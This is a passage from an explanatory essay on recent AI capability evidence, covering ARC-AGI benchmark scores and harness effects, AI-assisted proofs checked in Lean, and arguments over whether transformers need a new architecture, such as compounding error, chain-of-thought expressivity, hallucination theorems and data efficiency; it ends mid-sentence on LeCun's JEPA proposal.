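ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The best models solved about 3% of it in May. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 69–75% in early 2026, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, and the top score passed 90% in July. The human score of 100% means that at least two of the people tested solved each puzzle. A typical participant did not solve them all.

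Part of the rise came from what ARC Prize calls refinement loops. Software prompts the model for a candidate solution, tests it on the example pairs and sends the errors back for another try. The company Poetiq reached 54% this way in December 2025. The method suits these puzzles unusually well because the examples show whether a guess is wrong.

Some developers had also trained on ARC material. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), warned of new forms of contamination. ARC Prize sends the grids to models as digits without mentioning colours, yet some models named the correct colour for each digit in their reasoning, so they must have learned the colour code elsewhere.

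A hidden test set prevents a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles, including computer-generated ones. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a team called Fields Model scored 91.25% on the private set in the 2026 competition, up from the previous winner's 24.03%. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), adds that the system used open-source AI and ran without internet access. It could not have looked up the answers, but the team had built it to solve ARC puzzles.

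### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The scoring is meant to capture Chollet's second quantity. For each level that an AI system completes,

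score = (human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100 it scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only moves that change the game count as actions, so a model can think for as long as it likes between moves without losing points.

The human baseline is less settled. At launch, it was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median player among those who completed the level, from a pool of about 500 members of the public. The median is easier to match. If the second-best player needs 10 actions and the median player needs 15, an AI that takes 15 scores 44% against the second-best player and 100% against the median.

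| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch) | 0.37% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
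| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The launch figure comes from The Decoder, the May score from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores from Faisal.

A change of baseline can't explain much of this rise. For that change alone to turn 0.37% into 62.7%, the median player would have to need about thirteen times as many actions as the second-best. ARC Prize also changed its standard prompt, and *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* links to a revision that explicitly invites models to carry notes forward. The revision may have helped later models, but Opus 4.8 still scored only 1.5%.

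### What the two harnesses measure

In the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes down. A person under similar conditions would forget the reasoning behind each move unless they had written it down. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features. For Astra, it preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises older material when the record gets too long.

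The choice of harness affects Astra's score more than its reasoning effort does. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though those scores came from different harnesses. Within the Standard harness, scores still rose eightfold in about two months, from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

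OpenAI complained about the Standard harness in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses that developers build for the benchmark, but accepting general settings that every customer can use. This distinction seems right. With a hand-built harness, Opus 4.6 once scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so its success on the first game came from the people who wrote the harness. Memory that works for any task doesn't supply a strategy for a particular game.

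The adapter result is the fairer comparison with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard result is better for comparing companies' models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under the Standard conditions too.

In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it cost far more than the human players. The test uses 55 semi-private games, which ARC Prize withholds from the public but has to show to the models it tests. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed, so Astra cost about nineteen times as much per game as a person who completed it. Prices for a given capability have tended to fall quickly, however.

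### Did the developers train on similar games?

OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's training data, so outsiders don't know whether it included similar games. ARC Prize published some of the games, and a developer could write or generate many more. Experiments have shown that practice in many training environments improves a model's performance in new, similar ones, so a company with a thousand practice games could expect better results on the hidden games.

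But the hidden games are hard to prepare for. ARC Prize reports that an entrant in the 2026 competition found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. Astra also learned a good deal during play. It worked out each game's mechanics and recorded them in a compact notation it had made up, with entries for the lengths of moving parts or the position of each control. Nobody could have supplied those entries in advance for a game the model had never seen. Practice could still have taught it the general approach of exploring, writing down the rules and planning.

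People also have general strategies, and many of ARC Prize's participants had presumably played video games. But pretraining on a vast amount of text gave Astra far more prior experience than any of them had, even if its developers never used practice games. Action efficiency counts only the experience a player gains inside the game. Chollet's definition also accounts for what the player brings to the game, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure that for a language model.

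ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently, whereas these games have fixed rules and definite goals. In the first quarter of 2027, it plans to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, which will require players to come up with new ideas.

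A test of household work shows that performance outside such games is still uneven. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. The models got five practice runs per task and were then tested in rooms that had been changed. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine navigated a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine. The control software may partly explain the failures. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better controls raised Astra's success from 5 out of 10 attempts to 10 out of 10, with no change to the model.

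### Mathematics before 2026

Open problems in mathematics are a stronger test than a hidden test set, because nobody has a solution that could leak. AI systems first had to get good at problems that people had already solved.

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof was a specialized system that wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and people had to translate the problems into Lean first. It took up to three days to solve some problems, while the pupils had two sessions of four and a half hours each.

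A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems in ordinary prose, within the pupils' time limit. Olympiad officials marked Google's solutions, while OpenAI hired former medallists to mark its own. The companies no longer needed a system built only for proofs, but both had trained their models extensively on mathematics.

### The claims of autumn 2026

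In September OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* reported OpenAI's statement that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. The result concerns fluids under an outside force, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of its million-dollar problem allows. In November, Sözcü's *Türk matematikçi 167 yıllık soruyu çözdü* reported that the solution still had no official approval.

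Credit for the result is also in dispute. On the same day, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released related work showing that a smooth outside force can make some fluid equations break down. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster accused an OpenAI researcher of pressing him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, and the researcher denied it.

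In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the results without them could contain errors, so the manuscripts can't all be counted as established theorems.

The evidence is much better in the case of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers. On 20 November Alpöge published a proof he had found with Claude, written as 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement in the file, but a reviewer still has to verify that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis, that the proof adds no extra assumptions and that the checking software is sound.

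Mathematicians checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within about a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) compared the theorem with the standard formulation, which experts had already vetted, and two independent tools found an exact match. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms and that separately written checkers accept the proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but others can repeat them, and dozens of people have compiled the code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect argument.

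The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software and its library of theorems, declared "full confidence" in the result. An error now seems very unlikely. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, the institute cannot award the prize until the proof has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two more years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

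On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. Three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's Lean version, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), but nobody had yet documented a full review by human experts.

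### How much did people contribute?

Alpöge had prepared for the Riemann Hypothesis since childhood and had won a prize as America's top young mathematics researcher. He started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One technique in that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations. By his account, Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admits to only a limited grasp of some of the mathematics.

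By that account, Claude did much more than assist, but Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* concludes that it did not work autonomously. Alpöge has not released his prompts or said how much computing power he used, so nobody can check how he and Claude divided the work. People appear to have guided OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work less during the run, though they chose the problem, and OpenAI is again the source.

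### Does this count as untrained skill?

The Riemann proof refutes the training claim if that claim means that models beat people only on problems whose answers they have seen. Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for 167 years, so the result can't be explained as a lightly altered copy of a practice problem either. Anthropic itself had said in August that it did not expect current techniques to prove the hypothesis.

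A weaker form of the claim still holds, that models surpass people only in fields where developers have trained them heavily. Mathematics is the clearest example, because a program can check an answer or a Lean proof and reward the model millions of times. Human mathematicians also need years of training, so heavy practice doesn't make the models' skill less real. But it is unclear whether models learn mathematics as efficiently as people, because developers have not published how much mathematics their models practised on.

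GPT-5.6 Sol provides some evidence on whether mathematical skill carries over to other tasks. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI credits the model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem about networks. But even with retained reasoning, it scored only 38.3% on the benchmark's games, which ordinary people can solve. About five weeks later, OpenAI's Astra did well at both mathematics and the games. The published results don't show whether its general ability had improved or OpenAI had trained it on something closer to the games.

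Claude's work on the Riemann Hypothesis shows a similar gap within mathematics. When Alpöge asked it to explain the proof in words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called unreadable. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Software can confirm that a shorter formal proof is still valid, but not that an explanation is clear to a human reader, so developers can't train for clarity in the same way.

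## Which abilities are said to need a new architecture?

Language models have solved open problems in mathematics but fail to load a simulated washing machine. Some researchers think gaps like this come from the models' design and that more training won't close them. Yann LeCun made the best-known case in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He named understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning as essential to intelligence, and said language models can do none of these or only "in a very primitive way".

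A missing ability supports the architecture claim only if the cause is the network's structure, and not its training or its harness.

### Compounding error

LeCun's most quoted argument starts from the fact that language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token at a time and read their own output before producing the next. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

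(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and an answer of 1,000 tokens is almost never correct. Better training can lower the error rate, but the chance of a correct answer still falls towards zero as answers get longer.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no possibility of repair. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". Dropping the assumption about repair changes the result completely. If a model goes off course with a probability of 1% at each step, but gets back on course with a probability of 10% at each later step, the chance that it is on course settles at

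0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

however long the answer becomes. A proof checker or a set of software tests makes recovery more likely, because it tells the model that something has gone wrong. Miranda proposes testing which formula better fits models that work with such a checker, but reports no results.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that most of the risk of error lies in a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connections. If a 1,000-token answer has 20 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are almost always right, it succeeds about 82% of the time. But success still decays exponentially with length unless the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does but have not measured it. They cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If that share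 stayed fixed as answers grew, the decay would be slower but still exponential.

In experiments, errors do accumulate. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured the effect in text from models of the GPT-2 era, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated it in newer models. The researchers gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number, and told it at every turn which word's number to add to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, was nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%.

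Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so the error rate was not constant. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes, and larger models were no less prone to this. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors on repetitive tasks accumulate faster than they would if they were independent. LeCun's formula can therefore be too optimistic for models that answer without reasoning first.

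Reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier mistakes and let models carry out far more steps in one turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek's V3 failed at even four steps. R1, which DeepSeek built from V3, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100.

The same algebra shows why small improvements in accuracy matter. If accuracy per step is p, a model has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. The last improvement is less than a tenth of a percentage point, yet it makes the feasible task ten times as long. A model can therefore improve greatly on long tasks while its scores on short tests barely change.

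Developers can also correct errors from outside the model. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. For each move, the system asked a small model for answers until one answer led the others by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

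p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If each vote were 99% accurate, requiring a lead of three votes would give about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle without error. Requiring a lead of four would raise that to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues built a system that completed the puzzle without error, using ordinary models that did not reason at length.

The puzzle divides neatly into steps, and Meyerson and colleagues assumed that division from the start. Most jobs don't come already divided into steps, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the votes share. *LEAD* (2026) tries to keep the steps small while giving the model enough context to correct earlier errors. Its premise is that scaling makes each step more accurate but doesn't by itself stop errors from compounding. Even so, the million-move result rules out the strong form of LeCun's argument, because a system built on autoregressive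 models completed a very long chain of dependent steps.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

LeCun also objected that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token. A 92-layer network performs 92 rounds of processing per token whether the question is easy, hard or impossible. He took this as a sign that its reasoning was primitive.

A transformer that has to answer immediately faces a mathematical limit. One example is working out the final order of five numbered cups after a long list of instructions for rearranging them. A person would follow the instructions in order, but the transformer must combine them all in a fixed number of rounds. Even if it merges them in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on, it needs about ten rounds for 1,000 instructions and twenty for a million. If it worked this way, no fixed number of layers would be enough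 for every list.

Theorists describe the limit using TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a few simple types of gate. A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in this class. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), researchers widely believe, but have not proved, that the problem of rearranging five objects is outside it.

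Writing down intermediate steps lifts the restriction. The model can write the new order of the cups after each instruction and read it back, so each pass has to handle only one rearrangement. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how fast the number of steps grows with the length of the problem. If it grows only as the logarithm of the length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can solve more problems that have to be done in sequence. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, the model can solve exactly the problems in the class P, as *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises the result. These are the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

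These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. R1 is some evidence that training can at least teach a model to use more steps. In the interview, LeCun predicted that systems able to plan their answers would have a blueprint "extremely different" from that of autoregressive language models. R1, released ten months later, reasons at length before answering but is still an autoregressive transformer.

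LeCun also objected that generating many sequences of tokens and choosing the best is horribly inefficient. He would rather have a system refine one abstract draft before turning it into words. This inefficiency could be a good reason to build a different architecture, but it doesn't show that the present one can't do the task.

### What "hallucination is inevitable" proves

A hallucination, in the everyday sense, is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can avoid hallucination altogether. They define it more broadly, as any difference between a model's answer and that of an imagined "ground truth" function that answers every question correctly.

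A type of proof called a diagonal argument shows why some error is unavoidable. The proof starts with a numbered list of all the language models under consideration and a numbered list of the possible questions. It then constructs a ground truth in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. A computer can work out this ground truth by running each model and changing its answer. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

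The proof relies on models being computer programs and doesn't use any feature specific to transformers. Any new architecture that runs on a computer would face the same kind of limit, so the theorem can't be a reason to prefer a new architecture.

It also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong. Suppose the first question comes up half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model could be wrong on every question after the twentieth, an infinite number of them, and still make a mistake only about once in a million questions. Suzuki and colleagues (2025) defend this possibility in general in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

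Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the ground truth gives a different answer. Most users see an honest "I don't know" as the way to avoid hallucination, so a model that answered only when it was sure could satisfy them and still hallucinate by the theorem's definition.

Kalai and colleagues address that practical problem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), pointing to tests that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with a 20% chance of being right earns an average of 0.2 points by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank. If a wrong answer instead loses half a point, guessing earns an average of −0.2 points, so leaving a blank is better. Developers can change the scoring without changing the architecture, but a model also has to be able to tell when it is likely to be wrong.

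### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported what looked like a firm limit on reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested the models on the Tower of Hanoi, a block-stacking puzzle, a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, and River Crossing. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and a simulator checked every move.

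On the easiest puzzles, models without extended reasoning matched or outperformed the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on moderately hard puzzles. On the hardest, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. As puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were mostly well below their token limits. Giving them the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle did not help.

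*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that Apple's experiment confused reasoning with writing out long lists. It asked models instead for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Listing all 32,767 moves, at about ten tokens each, would take over 300,000 tokens, several times the 64,000 that Apple allowed. But the program is a textbook exercise, so a model that can write it may only be remembering it.

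The output limit can't explain why models began to fail at around eight disks, since that solution takes 255 moves and needs only a few thousand tokens. The critics also complained that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, so a model should not lose marks for failing those puzzles. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

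Several researchers instead attribute the collapse to small mistakes in carrying out a plan. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models followed the right plan for many moves before going wrong. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) relabelled the disks at random to stop models reciting a memorised solution, and asked for only the first part of the answer. Accuracy collapsed in the same way, and the curve matched the paper's model of accumulating random errors.

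But a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If it succeeded 97% of the time, a constant error rate per move would give it a 78% chance of success with eight disks. Instead, almost all the solutions it tried in its reasoning were wrong with eight or more disks. Either the error rate rises with the size of the puzzle or, as the shorter reasoning suggests, the models stop working through the whole solution.

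The failure on River Crossing is harder to explain as a slip in a long list of moves, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four moves, while it made around 100 correct moves in one large Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If so, the result supports the training claim more than the architecture claim.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) later tested somewhat newer models, such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy still fell sharply beyond a certain difficulty, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably prevent this. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so we can't infer from it how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

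A sudden collapse in performance can come from occasional slips as well as from pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues took it as a sign of pattern matching because they expected genuine reasoning to get worse gradually. But by their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi, a system that understands the puzzle perfectly but makes a mistake on one move in a thousand would succeed 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Success falls this fast because every extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

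Neither puzzle study compared transformers with another type of network, so the studies show that the tested models have limits but not that the architecture causes them. The limits matter when a model must work without tools, but a model that has tools can write and run a program that makes the moves.

### Learning after release

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction affects later conversations only if the software around the model saves it or the company uses it in a later training run. People keep learning as they work. Continual learning would similarly let models make lasting improvements from experience, without a separate retraining run.

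One substitute is to keep a record of past work in the model's context, the text it can read while answering. Gemini 3 Pro Preview accepts about a million tokens. A record of a colleague's conversations would fill that space in 11 working days if they talked and listened for eight hours a day at about 200 tokens a minute. Models also become less reliable as their context grows. In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, even when the record contained no mistakes.

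Memory files are another substitute. The model writes down what it has learned, and the harness shows it the notes when it needs them. Notes work well for facts and rules, such as a customer's preferred format, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. The biologist in Dwarkesh Patel's story, who could tell a macrophage from a lookalike, might find it easier to supply labelled slides than to write a rule. A harness can store those slides too, but the model has to process them again every time it uses them.

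GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games with OpenAI's memory features than without them, which suggests that memory outside the parameters can make a large difference. But a game is short, so this doesn't show that a model could build up months of experience in the same way.

The lack of continual learning may be a problem with the training method more than with the architecture. Companies can keep training a transformer after release, and do so when preparing a new version. The hard part is updating it often, from little experience, without damaging older skills or teaching it a user's mistakes. Christopher Kanan, who studies continual learning at the University of Rochester, thinks ideas from neuroscience and child development could solve many of AI's current problems. Those ideas might lead to a new architecture or to a new way of training transformers.

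### How many words does a learner need?

Children learn to speak from far less language than models are trained on. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the roughly 15 trillion tokens used to train Meta's Llama 3 with the 100 million words that a 13-year-old may have encountered. It describes the gap between children and conventional models as three to four orders of magnitude, but its figures for Llama 3 give a ratio of 150,000 to 1, which is more than five orders of magnitude. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate of 350 million words by college age, and Llama 3 was trained on over 40,000 times as much.

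Larger models learn more from each token, but scaling laws suggest that size alone can't close this gap. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, nearly 2,000 times as many as the 13-year-old has heard. This calculation extends the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, and it assumes that the training method and data quality stay the same.

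Better methods might help models learn more from limited data. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train models on no more words than a child could realistically hear. The limit in its Strict track is 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, these models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on meaning and knowledge of the world than models trained on synthetic data.

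Counting words leaves out most of a child's experience. A child who hears the word "cup" may also see one, hold it and drop it, while a text model gets only the word. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how efficiently children and models learn, though it is still a fair measure of how much text current models need.

### Can text teach a model about the physical world?

LeCun makes a different argument, based on what the child sees. He told Fridman that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, at 20 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, has taken in about 10^15 bytes of visual information. He put a language model's training text at about 2 × 10^13 bytes, one-fiftieth as much. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post that checks the arithmetic, suggests that his figure for the optic nerve may be ten times too high, in which case the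 child would have received only five times as much data as the model.

This is in tension with the argument from data efficiency. If vision counts as training data, children learn from more data than language models do, so their small number of words is less impressive. If it doesn't count, the fifty-fold difference is weak evidence of what text models lack. A critic can reconcile the two by arguing that seeing and handling things allows children to learn language from so few words. That is plausible and consistent with the weak results on meaning in *Baby Scale*, but comparing totals of words or bytes can't establish it.

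Bytes are also a crude measure of information. Fridman suggested that language is already compressed, since people have put what they know into it. LeCun agreed but said that repetition in visual data helps a learning system find structure. He also argued that most of what babies learn about objects never appears in text, because people don't need to tell one another what everyone knows. Fridman thought a model could infer much of this from indirect references, such as jokes about someone knocking over a cup.

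LeCun wants machines to have a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. A system with such a model can compare possible actions before choosing one. He thought predicting words would most probably not be enough to produce a world model. He also doubted methods that predict every detail of a video. His colleagues at Meta had tried these for about ten years, but their systems had not learned good representations of the world.

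The failures with the simulated washing machine give his view some support. But better control software improved Astra's results with real robot arms, so some failures may come from the connection between the model and the robot rather than a lack of physical understanding.

Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against LeCun's broader claims. He told Fridman that language models "certainly can't plan" and could not handle situations unlike those in their training. Astra worked out the rules of games it had not seen and used those rules to choose its moves, which requires some ability to predict what an action will do. But the games have simple grids and exact rules, so they are much easier to predict than a kitchen. OpenAI also hasn't said what it trained Astra on, so Astra's success doesn't show that predicting text alone was enough.

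Thorbecke writes in *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* that language models have turned out far more grounded than early critics expected. She notes that people often cite Helen Keller, the deaf and blind American writer, as evidence of how much language can teach. But Keller could still touch, smell and move through the world, so her case doesn't show what someone could learn from words alone.

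### Byrnes's case for brain-like learning

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he doesn't expect language models to scale to superintelligence, a broader argument than one based on a single failed task. He expects superintelligence to come from "brain-like AGI", a different kind of AI that nobody has built yet. According to Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes thinks this would be based on actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of a system chooses actions and another estimates how well things will turn out.

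Byrnes regards the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that begins with random settings. The brain's basic design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information. It also changed fairly little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with that one design invented farming, science and computers, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple general learning method exists and that researchers have not yet found it.

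He doesn't base this on the popular comparison between a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours and a self-driving system that needs vast amounts of driving data. He says the two aren't comparable because the teenager already has years of other experience.

The brain is good evidence that another route to general intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show that language models can't get there differently, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. The genome argument limits only how complicated the brain's starting design can be, and a simple design could still take a long time to discover. Byrnes needs a separate reason to expect language models to plateau first.

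Part of his reason is that he believes developers can't turn the post-training of language models into real continual learning. A language model that kept improving at an unfamiliar job for months without being retrained would be strong evidence against his position. It would look stronger if memory files and longer contexts stopped helping after a few weeks of work.

### Which limits are permanent?

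The arguments concern very different kinds of limit.

| Ability | Status | Would a new architecture be necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering every possible question correctly | Impossible in principle | It would not help, because the theorem covers other computer programs too |
| Solving long sequential problems in a single pass | Impossible in principle for a fixed-depth transformer, if a standard conjecture is true | Only if the model may not write intermediate steps |
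| Carrying out long tasks without error | Improving with larger models, reasoning and outside checks | Not on present evidence |
| Lasting learning from experience | Absent so far, with notes and long contexts as partial substitutes | Unknown, since a new training method might be enough |
| Learning language from as few words as a child | Absent so far | Unknown, but larger models alone are unlikely to achieve it |
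| Understanding and acting in the physical world | Uneven, with clear progress in simple games | Unknown, since data, training and control software also matter |

The two limits backed by mathematical proofs give the least support to the claim that some abilities need a new architecture. Continual learning and data efficiency support it better. In both areas, people do something that current models can't, although no theorem explains why.

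## Have alternative architectures done better?

In a fair test, an alternative architecture has to beat a well-tuned transformer that uses the same compute and data, and keep or widen its lead as compute and data increase. The transformer passed this test against the LSTM, since its advantage grew with compute.

The second part matters because a lead at small scale can disappear. Suppose the part of a transformer's loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.093), the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured. A rival starts 10% lower but falls only as C^(−0.083). Its lead is gone once compute has grown by a factor of

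(1/0.9)^(1/0.01) ≈ 38,000

If researchers first compared the two architectures at 10^18 FLOP, the curves would cross near 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Epoch estimates that training GPT-4 took more than 500 times that much compute.

The test favors transformers, because researchers have spent nine years tuning them and few people with a new design can afford a large training run. An alternative that hasn't passed may never have been trained at large scale.

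### Predicting embeddings instead of words or pixels

LeCun's proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns an observation, such as a video frame, into a list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor then predicts the embedding of what comes next. A model that predicts pixels has to guess how every leaf on a tree will move, whereas an encoder can drop the leaves and keep the tree. In a simple form, the training loss is

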